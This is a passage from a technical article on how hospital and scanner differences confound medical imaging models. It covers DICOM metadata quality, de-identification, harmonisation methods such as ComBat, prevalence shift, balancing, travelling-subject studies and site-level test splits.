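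The errors arose mainly because the scanner filled in the body part automatically from the examination protocol. Staff often chose a protocol meant for another region because it gave a better picture, and didn't then correct the entry. A protocol name can mislead researchers in the same way.

Missing entries are still common. Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, processed 151,090 examinations done in 2022 at two departments of University Hospital Erlangen. The body part was missing from 32% of all series (a series is the set of images from one run of a scanner), and from 24% after they excluded files such as reports, which need no body part. Laterality, the field for left or right, had no valid value in 95% of series. Many of those showed body parts with no left or right, but the value was also missing for 46%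 of knee series and 88% of hand series.

Neither audit measured errors in the equipment fields, which matter more for defining environments. Carré and colleagues report that the scanner model was missing for 38 of the 98 Henry Ford patients (39%). These data come from a single hospital in a public archive, and the field could have been empty from the start or lost before release.

Staff type some metadata fields by hand. *The role of metadata in reproducible computational research* (2020) attributes missing, wrong and non-standard entries in descriptive fields to this practice. If one technician enters "St Mary's" and another enters "ST MARYS HOSP", a program that groups images by exact text will count one hospital as two. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends converting free text and local codes to standard terms, and running validation software to catch missing fields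 and impossible values.

The header can also be right when the study's own records are wrong. *An open-source repository-based tool for quality control of imaging protocol compliance* describes a multicentre MRI study in which every site was supposed to use 5 mm slices for one type of scan, but one site used 7 mm throughout. The researchers discovered this from the headers only after the study had ended. A label based on the planned protocol would have put that site's images in the wrong group.

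### What de-identification removes

Hospitals remove identifying information before they share images, and this often includes the fields that define environments. The basic procedure in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026b* (2026) deletes the department name, and either deletes the institution name, device serial number, detector identifier and protocol name or replaces them with blank or dummy values. Manufacturer and model name are not on the list of fields to change, so files processed this way may still contain them.

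The reason is privacy, since knowing which machine scanned a patient greatly reduces the number of people the patient could be. But the standard also has options for keeping the identity of the institution and the device. NEMA gives several reasons to keep the device fields. For example, some corrections for uneven images require the scanner's serial number.

For most machine learning, researchers need to know only which images came from the same place. A curator could replace each hospital name and serial number with its own random code wherever it appears. That would preserve the environments without publishing the names, although someone might still identify a hospital from its number of patients or its unusual equipment. Curators have to do this before release, because nobody can rebuild the groups reliably once every hospital has the same dummy value.

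### Upgrades that keep the device name

A software upgrade can change how a scanner turns detector readings into an image while the hospital, model and serial number stay the same. The Software Versions field should reflect the upgrade, if someone filled it in and the curators kept it. The hospital chooses the Station Name, so it can stay the same even when staff replace the whole machine.

Software might have a large effect on images. *Automated quality control analysis for American College of Radiology (ACR) digital mammography* compared two Fujifilm mammography systems of the same model that ran different software versions. The images were of a phantom, a test object that stands in for the patient, so anatomy did not vary. The pixel values differed substantially, which the researchers attributed to image processing. They didn't follow one machine through an upgrade, so other differences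 between the two systems could have contributed.

Researchers can combine the serial number and software version into one label, so that a machine counts as a new environment after each upgrade. If the version is missing, they can look for a sudden change in the images over time, but this requires the acquisition dates, which the basic de-identification procedure deletes or blanks. The procedure also removes the date of the last calibration.

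### Tissue from one hospital, scans from another

In pathology, "site" can mean either the hospital that treated the patient or the laboratory that scanned the slide. The treating hospital determines the case mix and usually how staff preserve the tissue. The scanning laboratory determines the scanner, its calibration and the file compression. Staining may happen at either place, or at a third.

If five hospitals send stained slides to one laboratory with one scanner, differences between the hospitals' images can come from fixation, staining or patients, but not from the scanner. If each hospital scans its own slides on its own scanner, the hospital and scanner labels group the images in the same way, and researchers can separate their effects only by rescanning some slides on another machine. A dataset should therefore have one column for the source of the tissue and another for the scanner.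 DICOM defines Institution Name as the institution where the equipment is located, so this field should contain the name of the scanning laboratory, not the hospital that sent the slides.

Codes for the source of the tissue need checking too. The Cancer Genome Atlas gives each patient a code for the contributing institution, and Carré and colleagues list these codes for their brain tumour patients. Henry Ford appears as 06 for its 46 patients with glioblastoma, a fast-growing tumour, and as DU for its 52 with lower-grade glioma. A researcher who treated each code as a separate hospital would split Henry Ford's patients exactly by diagnosis. Merging the codes would give one environment with many patients of each tumour type.

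### How finely to divide the patients

Narrower environment labels leave fewer diseased cases in each group. In a hypothetical study, 150 of 3,000 patients (5%) have the disease. The patients come from 6 hospitals with 20 scanners and 60 scanner-protocol pairs in total. For simplicity, groups at each level are the same size, and disease is unrelated to group.

| Environment | Number | Patients in each | Diseased cases in each, on average | Expected number with fewer than 5 diseased cases |
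|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 6 | 500 | 25 | 0 |
| Scanner | 20 | 150 | 7.5 | 2 to 3 |
| Scanner-protocol pair | 60 | 50 | 2.5 | 54 |

A pair with 50 patients has about a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of including no diseased cases, so about four or five of the 60 pairs would have none.

Small numbers of diseased cases also make results in each environment very uncertain. If a classifier detects 80% of diseased cases, the standard error of that percentage is √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*), where *n* is the number of diseased cases. This error is 8 percentage points for a hospital, about 15 for a scanner and 25 for a scanner-protocol pair. Even if a classifier worked equally well everywhere, its measured detection rate would vary greatly between pairs.

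In real data, patients are usually spread unevenly across scanners, so some scanner labels cover very few of them. Among the Henry Ford patients with a known scanner model in the dataset Carré and colleagues used, 31 were scanned on the most common model, and three other models had one patient each. Even a hospital label can be too narrow to cover both tumour types. In the same dataset, MD Anderson, Duke and the University of California, San Francisco contributed only glioblastomas, and St Joseph contributed only lower-grade tumours.

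But a coarse label can hide the difference researchers want to correct. If a hospital in the invented study has three scanners and one inverts the greys, harmonisation by hospital would apply the same correction to all three. A reasonable compromise is to start with the individual scanner and software version, then combine any group that is too small with groups that share its scanner model and have similar settings. Researchers can keep the hospital in a second column, since merging scanners across hospitals would otherwise hide differences in patients and labelling.

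### Checking a label against the images

Researchers can check a label against the images before using it. For example, they can extract features with a pretrained network, cluster them without using metadata, and count how many images from each labelled group fall into each cluster. If images from one scanner fall into two clusters, its label may combine two protocols, or images from before and after an upgrade. It's best to start with healthy patients of similar age and sex, so that the clusters don't just reflect disease or anatomy.

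Header values can also show that one label may cover more than one imaging environment. Källman (2011) automatically tracked the exposure index, a number that reflects how much radiation reached the detector, and identified 281 changes in its level that needed investigation, most of them abrupt. Compared with a person's judgement of the same data, the method had a sensitivity of 87% for abrupt changes and a specificity of 99.7%. Researchers can check whether the software or protocol changed on the date of an abrupt change, but the change doesn't show that the images differ enough to affect a classifier.

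Two metadata labels sometimes describe what is effectively one source. To check, researchers can train a probe to tell the two groups apart and test it on new patients. If the AUC is close to 0.5, merging the groups may be safe, but the evidence is weak when the groups are small. With 50 test images from each scanner, a probe that guesses at random will have an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests, so a weak real difference could go unnoticed. Merging may also be unsafe when two hospitals produce indistinguishable images but apply different standards for a positive diagnosis.

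A network can also search for individual wrong headers. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes MR-CLIP, a model that learns to match MRI scans with text listing their settings. A poor match between a scan and its header suggests that the header is wrong. When the researchers corrupted up to 75% of the test headers, MR-CLIP detected large errors almost perfectly but had more trouble with subtle ones, such as a few missing or swapped entries. Changes to Series Description, a free-text field, had little effect, partly because the researchers considered it too noisy to use when grouping scans for training. Real errors may be harder to find than these artificial ones.

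### Measured settings instead of names

Hospital and scanner names sort images into discrete groups, but exposure time and radiation dose vary continuously. *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift* (Kilim, Olar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such measurements could predict where a model would fail. It used 35,090 mammograms from three Hungarian hospitals, with 12 numerical header values per image, including exposure time, dose, detector temperature, compression force and breast thickness.

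The researchers reduced the 12 values to two with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each image became a point on a plane, and the distance between two points indicated how differently the machines had taken the two images. Hospitals A and B used the same scanner model with different software versions, and hospital C used a Siemens machine.

The researchers trained a network on images from hospital A to tell women under 58 from older ones. They used age in place of a diagnosis because age labels are almost free of error. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points on images taken under other conditions. They had divided the images from hospital C into three groups, and accuracy was lower in the groups further from the training images on the plane. A single label for hospital C would have hidden that difference.

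In another experiment, they trained only on images near the centre of A's cluster and tested at increasing distances from it. At the same distance, accuracy was similar across hospitals, except at one point. A hospital that knows its own settings might therefore be able to estimate how much worse a model will do there, which no one can do from the hospital's name alone.

The study doesn't prove that the machine settings caused the whole drop. Breast thickness, compression force and dose depend partly on the woman's body, so images that are far apart on the plane may also show different kinds of breast. The header values alone predicted the age group with 56.75% accuracy, slightly better than guessing. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* describes a cleaner design, in which researchers image the same removed breast tissue under different settings.

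Measured values help only if the header still contains them. Kilim and colleagues had them because the Hungarian hospitals had removed only personal data. The two public mammography collections in their study, CMMD and CBIS-DDSM, lacked them. Kilim and colleagues suggest that developers choose training images evenly across the range of settings, but they didn't test this. They did try adversarial training with the measured values in place of hospital names, but it didn't improve on existing methods.

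### Several labels at once

Researchers may need to correct for manufacturer, slice thickness and reconstruction method together. If the invented study had 3 manufacturers, 4 thicknesses and 3 reconstruction methods, a combined label would create 36 groups, with an average of about 83 patients and 4 diseased cases in each. Correcting for one variable at a time would require at most 4 groups, with an average of at least 750 patients in each.

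Nested ComBat applies ComBat, a statistical method that estimates and removes each group's effect on a measurement, to one label at a time. Horng, Singh and colleagues (2022) extended ComBat to several labels in *Generalized ComBat harmonization methods for radiomic features with multi-modal distributions* and developed the approach further later that year in *Improved generalized ComBat methods for harmonization of radiomic features*. Because each step works on the output of the previous one, the order of the labels can matter. The steps can also miss an effect that appears only in one combination of labels, such as a reconstruction method that distorts measurements only when slices are thin.

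*Resampling and harmonization for mitigation of heterogeneity in image parameters* applied a version of this method to breast and lung cancer scans. It chose the harmonised version of the data in which the fewest features still differed detectably between groups. That criterion favours thorough removal of group differences but doesn't measure whether useful information survived. To limit the loss, the study set the method to protect patients' outcomes and clinical characteristics. A statistical test may also miss differences between groups simply because they have too few patients.

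### Groups inferred from the images

If the metadata are missing, researchers can cluster the images and use the clusters as labels. AutoComBat, from Carré and colleagues, clusters images by 15 header values, by 15 measures of image quality such as noise and contrast, or by both. It requires at least five patients in each cluster, then runs ComBat with the clusters in place of hospitals.

Carré and colleagues tested it on patches of the brain's white matter, which should look much the same in everyone. For each of 91 measurements, they checked whether harmonisation clearly reduced the variation between patients. The table gives the percentage of measurements that improved for two types of MRI scan.

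| Labels used for harmonisation | T1-weighted with contrast agent | T2-FLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 68% | 79% |
| Clusters from header values | 62% | 60% |
| Clusters from image quality | 75% | 8% |
| Clusters from both | 54% | 52% |

Clusters based on image quality did better than hospital names on one type of scan but failed almost completely on the other. Clusters based on header values were more consistent, but did slightly worse than hospital names on the first type and clearly worse on the second. These results support using inferred groups as a fallback when labels are missing, and researchers should test them separately for each type of scan.

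The clusters may also reflect disease. Large tumours can change an image's contrast and brightness, so an algorithm that groups images by quality could put many of the sickest patients together. Harmonisation might then remove signs of the tumour. Researchers can compare the diagnoses in each cluster before using it. Clustering also can't detect a difference that doesn't affect the pixels, such as one hospital's stricter standard for calling a scan positive.

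## Checking whether site can be separated from diagnosis

Before training a model or correcting the data, researchers can count how many patients with each diagnosis came from each site. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) gives these counts for 805 people whose brain activity was recorded with functional MRI at nine sites in Japan.

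| Site | Healthy | Depression | Autism | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATR institute, TimTrio scanner | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ATR institute, Verio scanner | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiroshima University Hospital | 66 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiroshima Kajikawa Hospital | 29 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiroshima University, Center of Innovation | 10 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
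| Kyoto Prefectural University of Medicine | 52 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Kyoto University | 35 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Showa University | 40 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 12 |
| University of Tokyo | 142 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Five sites scanned both healthy people and people with depression. Researchers can look for signs of depression at each site and check whether the same signs appear at the other four. Only Showa University scanned people with autism. Researchers can compare them with Showa's 40 healthy volunteers, but they can't check the result at another site. Comparing autism directly with obsessive-compulsive disorder is riskier still, because no site scanned both groups. The healthy volunteers at Showa and Kyoto Prefectural could serve as a common reference, but only if the volunteers at the two sites are alike and each scanner affects patients and volunteers equally.

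For any one disease and any two sites, the counts usually show one of these patterns.

| Pattern | What the site alone reveals | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prevalence at both sites | Nothing about the diagnosis (AUC 0.5) | Pool the sites, after checking age, severity and labelling |
| Unequal prevalence, with ill and healthy patients at both | Part of the diagnosis (AUC between 0.5 and 1) | Compare patients within each site; balance or weight the data |
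| All ill patients at one site, all healthy ones at the other | The whole diagnosis (AUC 1) | Collect more data or bring in outside knowledge |

Differences between sites can explain an entire result. *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* reports that a classifier's estimated accuracy fell from 80% to chance level once the analysis accounted for two levels of site-related differences. The finding applies to one algorithm and one way of representing the scans, so it doesn't show that brain scans contain no information about ADHD.

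The totals can also hide a lack of overlap between the hospitals' patients. If hospital A's ill patients are all over 60 and hospital B's are all under 40, the table looks fine, but any difference between the two groups could come from age or from the scanner. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, looked for this problem in 27 collections of brain scans, using only age, sex and continent. When they matched people across each pair of collections, fewer than 30 samples remained in 242 of the 351 pairs. In one pair, one collection had only women and the other had only men. The researchers note that in many such cases even infinite data of the same kind could not show whether the scanners differ.

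Standard correction methods still return an answer in these cases because they extrapolate from the ages each site scanned. In Bridgeford and colleagues' simulations, this worked when the measurement changed linearly with age. When the relationship was curved, these methods estimated the scanner effect incorrectly unless the ages overlapped almost perfectly.

### When all the cases come from one site

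Suppose hospital A contributed every pneumonia case and hospital B every healthy patient. The early COVID-19 datasets had a similar problem because their positives and negatives came from separate collections. If the lower lung is on average 5 units brighter in A's images than in B's, the difference could come from pneumonia, A's scanner, or both. More patients collected the same way would make the estimate of the total difference more precise, but wouldn't show how much each contributes.

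No algorithm can get around this. Suppose the machines are identical and pneumonia brightens the lung, or suppose instead that pneumonia leaves no trace and hospital A's machine brightens every image. The images, diagnoses and hospital names are the same in both cases, so any training procedure produces the same classifier. That classifier detects pneumonia in the first case and a machine in the second. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) makes the more general point that opposing causal models can be constructed to fit any training set equally well, so every method of reducing bias relies on causal assumptions.

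Information from outside the dataset, such as images of healthy patients from hospital A or scans of the same people at both hospitals, can make it possible to separate site from diagnosis. Anatomical knowledge helps less. Researchers can cover the metal marker in the corner of the image because they know pneumonia doesn't change it, but the lung area also contains signs of which site produced the image.

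### Three demands on the features

Researchers who want a model to "ignore the hospital" may mean any of three conditions. Below, *f* stands for the model's features, *S* for the site and *Y* for the diagnosis, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

- **Independence from site** (*f* ⊥ *S*): the features have the same distribution at every site, so nobody can use them to guess the hospital.
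- **Independence given the diagnosis** (*f* ⊥ *S* | *Y*): the features of patients with pneumonia have the same distribution at every site, and so do those of patients without it.
- **A stable relation to the diagnosis** (*Y* ⊥ *S* | *f*): patients with the same features have the same probability of pneumonia at every site.

Researchers who study fairness between demographic groups apply the same conditions to a classifier's predictions. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) defines these conditions as demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive rate parity.

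The next table shows which differences between hospitals violate each condition. It assumes that only one difference is present at a time and that the features otherwise contain only signs of the disease.

| Difference between hospitals | Independence from site | Independence given the diagnosis | Stable relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Equipment and settings | Fails if they alter the features | Fails if they alter the features | Usually fails if they alter the features |
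| Labelling standard | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| How the disease looks, for example its severity | Fails | Fails | Usually fails |
| Patients' age or sex | Fails if the features reflect them | Fails if the features reflect them | Can hold |

Differences in labelling between hospitals don't affect independence from site, because that condition doesn't involve the diagnosis. They break the other two conditions because a hospital that counts "possible pneumonia" as positive will have milder cases in its positive group than one that doesn't. The last entry in the table follows Castro and colleagues, who explain that if the image determines the label, a predictor trained on one population remains valid in another, as long as the training data cover the same range of patients.

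When prevalence differs between hospitals, the relation between an image pattern and the diagnosis is not stable, even if the disease looks the same at each hospital. Suppose a pattern in the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, at both Mount Sinai and NIH. With Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, the odds of pneumonia before looking at the image are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52. Seeing the pattern multiplies these odds by ten, which gives a probability of 84%. At NIH, with a prevalence of 1.2%, the same pattern gives a probability of 11%.

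If disease prevalence differs between sites, features that are useful for diagnosis can't be independent of site both overall and given the diagnosis. At each site, the distribution of the features is a mixture of the distributions for ill and healthy patients, weighted by prevalence. If those two distributions are the same at two sites but prevalence differs, the mixtures can match only if the features are distributed identically in ill and healthy patients, which would make them useless for diagnosis. If prevalence is equal, features that are independent of site given the diagnosis are also independent of site overall, and the same feature values imply the same probability of disease at every site.

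Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that whether a predictor should be independent of site overall, or only given the diagnosis, depends on what causes what. Their goal is a predictor whose answer wouldn't change if only an irrelevant factor, such as the hospital, were different. When the disease causes the appearance of the image, such a predictor must be independent of site given the diagnosis. When the image causes the label, and an unobserved common cause links site and label, it must be independent of site overall. Choosing the wrong condition can throw away useful information or fail to produce the intended behaviour. Even the right condition doesn't guarantee that a predictor ignores the factor. Veitch and colleagues tested this on text, not on medical images.

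The causal direction between image and label is sometimes clear in medical imaging. A dermatologist's rating of a skin lesion photograph depends on the image, while a biopsy result does not. Castro and colleagues point out that labels from radiology reports are ambiguous, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. Many chest X-ray labels come from such reports, so the right choice for those collections is uncertain.

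Without overlap, the conditions can be misleading. If every pneumonia case comes from A and every healthy patient comes from one other hospital, the mark of A's machine appears in every ill patient's image and in no healthy patient's. The mark then meets both conditions that involve the diagnosis, because neither group includes a second hospital for comparison and the mark always goes with the same diagnosis. A method that enforces either condition could appear to succeed with a classifier that detects only the machine. Requiring independence from site would exclude the mark, but it would also exclude every real sign of pneumonia.

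### The cost of independence from site

If the features are independent of site, a yes-or-no predictor that uses only those features must say "yes" at the same rate at every site. Zhao and Gordon proved that when prevalence differs between sites, such a predictor's errors cannot fall below a minimum that is greater than zero.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the prevalences at two sites, and *q* the share of images that get a "yes" at each. At site 1, let *m* be the share of all images that are missed cases and *a* the share that are false alarms. The predictor says "yes" to all the diseased cases except the missed ones, and also to the false alarms, so

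*q* = *p*₁ − *m* + *a*.

The difference *m* − *a* therefore equals *p*₁ − *q*. The error rate *e*₁ is *m* + *a*, which can't be smaller than the absolute difference between *m* and *a*, so *e*₁ ≥ |*p*₁ − *q*|. The same argument gives *e*₂ ≥ |*p*₂ − *q*|. Adding the two,

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ |*p*₁ − *q*| + |*p*₂ − *q*| ≥ |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.

Pneumonia prevalence is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so if predictions are perfectly independent of site, the error rates at the two hospitals must sum to at least 0.330. Predicting "no" for every image gives error rates of 0.342 and 0.012, which sum to 0.354. Perfect independence would therefore leave almost no room to improve on a predictor that ignores the image. For example, a predictor that made no mistakes at NIH would predict "yes" for 1.2% of images at both hospitals, and so would miss at least 96% of Mount Sinai's pneumonia cases.

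Partial independence lowers the floor. By the same reasoning, the floor is 0.230 if the two "yes" rates differ by 10 percentage points. The floor is also low when prevalences are close. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained features to hide whether a radiograph came from NIH or CheXpert, and they warn that enforcing this too strongly can remove signal that predicts the label. But pneumonia rates in their training images were only 0.9% and 2.4%, so the floor would be about 0.015.

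Site-specific thresholds change the result because the model no longer has to predict pneumonia equally often at both hospitals. Suppose a score perfectly ranks patients within each hospital by likelihood of pneumonia, from 0 to 1. The scores are spread evenly at both hospitals, so they don't reveal the site. With one shared threshold, the two hospitals' error rates sum to at least 0.330. If the top 34.2% at Mount Sinai and the top 1.2% at NIH are classified as positive instead, there are no errors. This lower bound therefore doesn't limit the AUC within a hospital. However, a network would have to know the hospital to calculate this rank from an image, which defeats the purpose of separating site from diagnosis.

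Independence from site given the diagnosis sets no such floor, and a perfect predictor satisfies it. So does an imperfect predictor that, at both hospitals, detects 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. It outputs "yes" for 34% of images at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH. Its error rates are 0.134 and 0.101, which sum to 0.235, well below the floor for predictors with equal "yes" rates. However, the relation between its output and the diagnosis isn't stable across hospitals, since a "yes" is correct 81% of the time at Mount Sinai and 9% of the time at NIH.

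The floor measures disagreement with the recorded labels, which may be inconsistent. If two hospitals had identical patients and different recorded prevalences only because one labelled more generously, it would be right for a predictor to give positive results equally often at both. Mount Sinai used a looser standard than NIH, so part of the 0.330 may come from inconsistent labelling rather than wrong predictions.

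### Balancing and weighting the training data

Researchers can often equalize prevalence across sites in the training data instead of removing site information from the features. The simplest method is *subsampling*, which discards images until the rates match. This can discard most of a site's data. NIH had about 1,345 images with pneumonia and roughly 110,800 without. To raise its prevalence to Mount Sinai's 34.2%, researchers could keep only about 2,590 of the images without pneumonia and would discard nearly 98% of them.

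*Weighting* keeps every image but lets some count more. If the target is a prevalence of 10% at both hospitals, each pneumonia image gets a weight of 0.10 divided by its hospital's rate. That is 8.3 at NIH and 0.29 at Mount Sinai, so one NIH case counts as much as 28 from Mount Sinai. A few mislabelled NIH images could have a large effect. If a hospital has no cases, the formula divides by zero, so weighting can't create overlap.

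Researchers can also build *matched subsets* by pairing each patient at one site with a similar patient at another. Bridgeford and colleagues require the same sex where possible and a close match on age, and exclude anyone without a partner. Their correction then relies on people whom either site could have scanned. Matching can only account for recorded variables, so it can't remove a difference in disease severity that nobody recorded.

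Balancing has a side effect even when it works. Castro and colleagues note that rebalancing the classes creates a prevalence shift between the training data and the clinic. A model trained on data with 34.2% pneumonia at every hospital will overestimate the risk at a hospital where the rate is 1.2%, unless developers adjust its scores.

### When an added hospital makes the model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when developers simply add another hospital's images. They used nine labels and four chest X-ray collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest). Label prevalence differed widely between collections. For example, edema (fluid build-up in the lungs) appeared in 26.0% of CheXpert images and 1.2% of PadChest images.

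For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They tested both networks on new images from the two collections, grouped by collection and by whether the patient had the disease. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though half of the test used images from the added source. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings, so some of the benefit of adding a hospital came just from having more images.

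To test whether the networks were using hospital identity, Compton and colleagues separated patients who would be classified correctly by a hospital shortcut from those who would be misclassified. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, the shortcut correctly classifies A's ill patients and B's healthy ones. In 37 of the 47 settings where performance got worse, accuracy rose for patients the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Better recognition of the disease does not easily explain this pattern.

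Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold, however, and a network trained on a smaller share of diseased images will usually predict disease less often. That alone could lower its accuracy for ill patients at both hospitals, and it may help explain why results tended to be worse when the added collection had a lower prevalence than the original. The split between the two kinds of patients suggests that the shortcut was involved, but a better threshold might eliminate some of the 47 failures. Zech and colleagues measured AUC instead, and their jointly trained network had the highest score at the outside hospital.

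Adding a collection almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so the network relies less on hospital identity. They didn't test this, and differences in labelling could also be responsible.

The researchers balanced the two collections by removing healthy images from the one with the lower prevalence until the rates matched. In 45 of the 47 settings where the added images had lowered accuracy, this improved on the unbalanced pair, but it beat training on a single collection in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the other 61 settings, probably because it discarded data. With the amount of training data held fixed, the share of settings that lost accuracy dropped from 27% to 16%.

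Lost data may not be the only reason that balancing fails. Hospital and diagnosis can be unrelated in the dataset as a whole but still related among images that look alike. For example, if a lung can look hazy because of either pneumonia or hospital A's image processing, knowing that a hazy image came from A makes pneumonia less likely, so a network can still improve its predictions by recognising A. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work that predicts such failures when the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the features for that label predicted the hospital least accurately (93%, compared with 99%).

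The benefit of adding data from other hospitals is also uncertain outside imaging. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) considers one hospital in eICU, a collection of intensive care data, that could add training data from 11 others, and finds that none of them guarantees an improvement. A sensible precaution is to also train a single-hospital model and keep the added data only if the combined model does better on both ill and healthy patients at each hospital.

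### Scanning the same people at several sites

Balancing makes patient numbers equal, but the patients may still differ between sites. In a *travelling-subject study*, every site scans the same people, so differences between the sites' scans can't come from recruitment.

Yamashita and colleagues sent nine healthy men, aged 24 to 32, to 12 sites for 411 scanning sessions in total. From each scan they calculated 35,778 connection strengths, which measure how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. They then fitted one model to these scans and those of patients and volunteers scanned under the same protocol. The model treats each connection strength as the sum of the overall average, an equipment effect, a recruitment effect, a disorder effect, a personal effect for each traveller, and noise.

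Comparing travellers scanned at both sites separates the effect of equipment from that of recruitment. Suppose, as an invented example, that a connection is 0.05 stronger at site A than at site B in the travellers, but 0.08 stronger at A when each site scans its own healthy volunteers. The equipment then accounts for 0.05, and differences between the volunteers account for the remaining 0.03. A correction should subtract only the 0.05.

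The researchers measured the size of each effect by its standard deviation across connections. The equipment effect was 0.041, larger than the effects of schizophrenia (0.038), depression (0.033) and autism (0.030). The recruitment effect was 0.027 for healthy volunteers and about 0.02 for patients with depression or schizophrenia. The autism figure also includes a recruitment effect that the model couldn't separate, because every autistic participant came from Showa. Scans of travelling subjects can be used to measure the effect of Showa's scanner, but not to check whether its autistic patients are typical.

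The study also compared two explanations of the recruitment effect. Sites might recruit at random from one population and differ only by chance, or they might recruit from different populations. The second explanation fitted better, which suggests that adding sites is more useful than adding patients at the same sites. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from healthy volunteers at only six sites.

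The travelling-subject method, which subtracts the equipment effect, reduced that effect by 29% in held-out data, compared with 3% for ComBat. The test favoured the travelling-subject method because it was the only one fitted with scans of the nine male travellers, and the scoring used more scans of the same men. In tests on independent data, ComBat predicted depression and age best but did worse than no correction for schizophrenia. The travelling-subject method did better than no correction on all three.

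The main obstacle is the cost of sending every traveller to every site. Scans of nine young men may also not show how a scanner affects older patients or those who move more. Bridgeford and colleagues add that a person's state can change between visits, so researchers should randomise the order of the sites or record the changes. Travellers can't be used to correct data from a site that none of them visited. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* used travellers to correct its original dataset but ComBat for the independent one.

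### Using local prevalence openly

A hospital's true disease rate is legitimate information. A doctor would reasonably be more suspicious of the same faint shadow in an intensive care unit than in a routine outpatient check. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities at one prevalence, developers can convert them to another. With *π* for prevalence,

new odds = old odds × [*π*new/(1 − *π*new)] ÷ [*π*old/(1 − *π*old)].

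A patient with a 50% score from a model that fits Mount Sinai's rate has odds of 1. At a hospital with NIH's rate, the odds become 0.0121/0.520, or 0.023, so the probability is about 2.3%. The correction assumes independence given the diagnosis, which means that ill patients' images look alike at both hospitals, and healthy patients' images do too. The correction doesn't change how a model ranks patients within a hospital.

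The formula uses the hospital's prevalence as a number that anyone can check and replace. A network that has learned to recognise Mount Sinai has the hospital's old prevalence built into its scores, where staff can't see or update it. If developers also apply the formula to those scores, they count prevalence twice. Training on balanced data before applying each hospital's own prevalence reduces this risk.

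*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that a decision rule tuned at one prevalence may not suit another, and that accuracy, one of the most common measures, can change greatly with prevalence. A classifier that labels every image negative is 98.8% accurate at NIH's rate and 65.8% accurate at Mount Sinai's. Prevalence at a site also changes over time. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) mentions the season as one cause, so a rate measured in January may be wrong by July.

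Site can carry other useful information. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes groups of patients who are diagnosed later, so the same disease looks more severe in their images. If this is true of a hospital's patients, a model might do better by using the hospital's identity. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) adds that in such cases the disease may not be equally easy to detect in every group, so unequal performance alone doesn't show that a model is biased. Both papers discuss demographic groups, but the reasoning also applies to hospitals.

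Developers need to know why a hospital's rate is high before they use it. Part of Mount Sinai's 34.2% probably reflects its looser labelling standard, and using that figure would raise every patient's estimated risk for a reason unrelated to their health. Having the same radiologists label a random sample of images from each hospital would give a better estimate.

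## Splitting and matching test data by site

Balancing the training data can weaken a hospital shortcut, but researchers can only tell whether it did by testing the model on images where recognising the hospital doesn't help. They can use images from hospitals that weren't in the training data, or they can use the same hospitals and compare patients who have the disease with patients who don't but had similar symptoms and were scanned in the same department on the same scanner.

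### Patients first, then hospitals

Any split has to keep each patient's images together. If three of a patient's radiographs are in the training set and a fourth is in the test set, a network may recognise the patient's anatomy in the fourth. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites brain MRI research in which splitting by person instead of by image slice changed accuracy by tens of percentage points.

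Splitting data by patient still puts every hospital in both the training and test sets. That is fine if the model will only be used at those hospitals. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises researchers to hold out whatever will be new when the model is in use, so a claim about performance at new hospitals requires testing on hospitals left out of training. The paper adds that repeating the wrong kind of split many times only makes the wrong answer look stable.

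*Leave-one-site-out validation* trains a model on all sites but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every site. With six hospitals, this produces six models and six test results. Developers usually then use data from all six to train the model they will release. The test results may slightly underestimate the final model's performance, because each tested model was trained on one fewer hospital.

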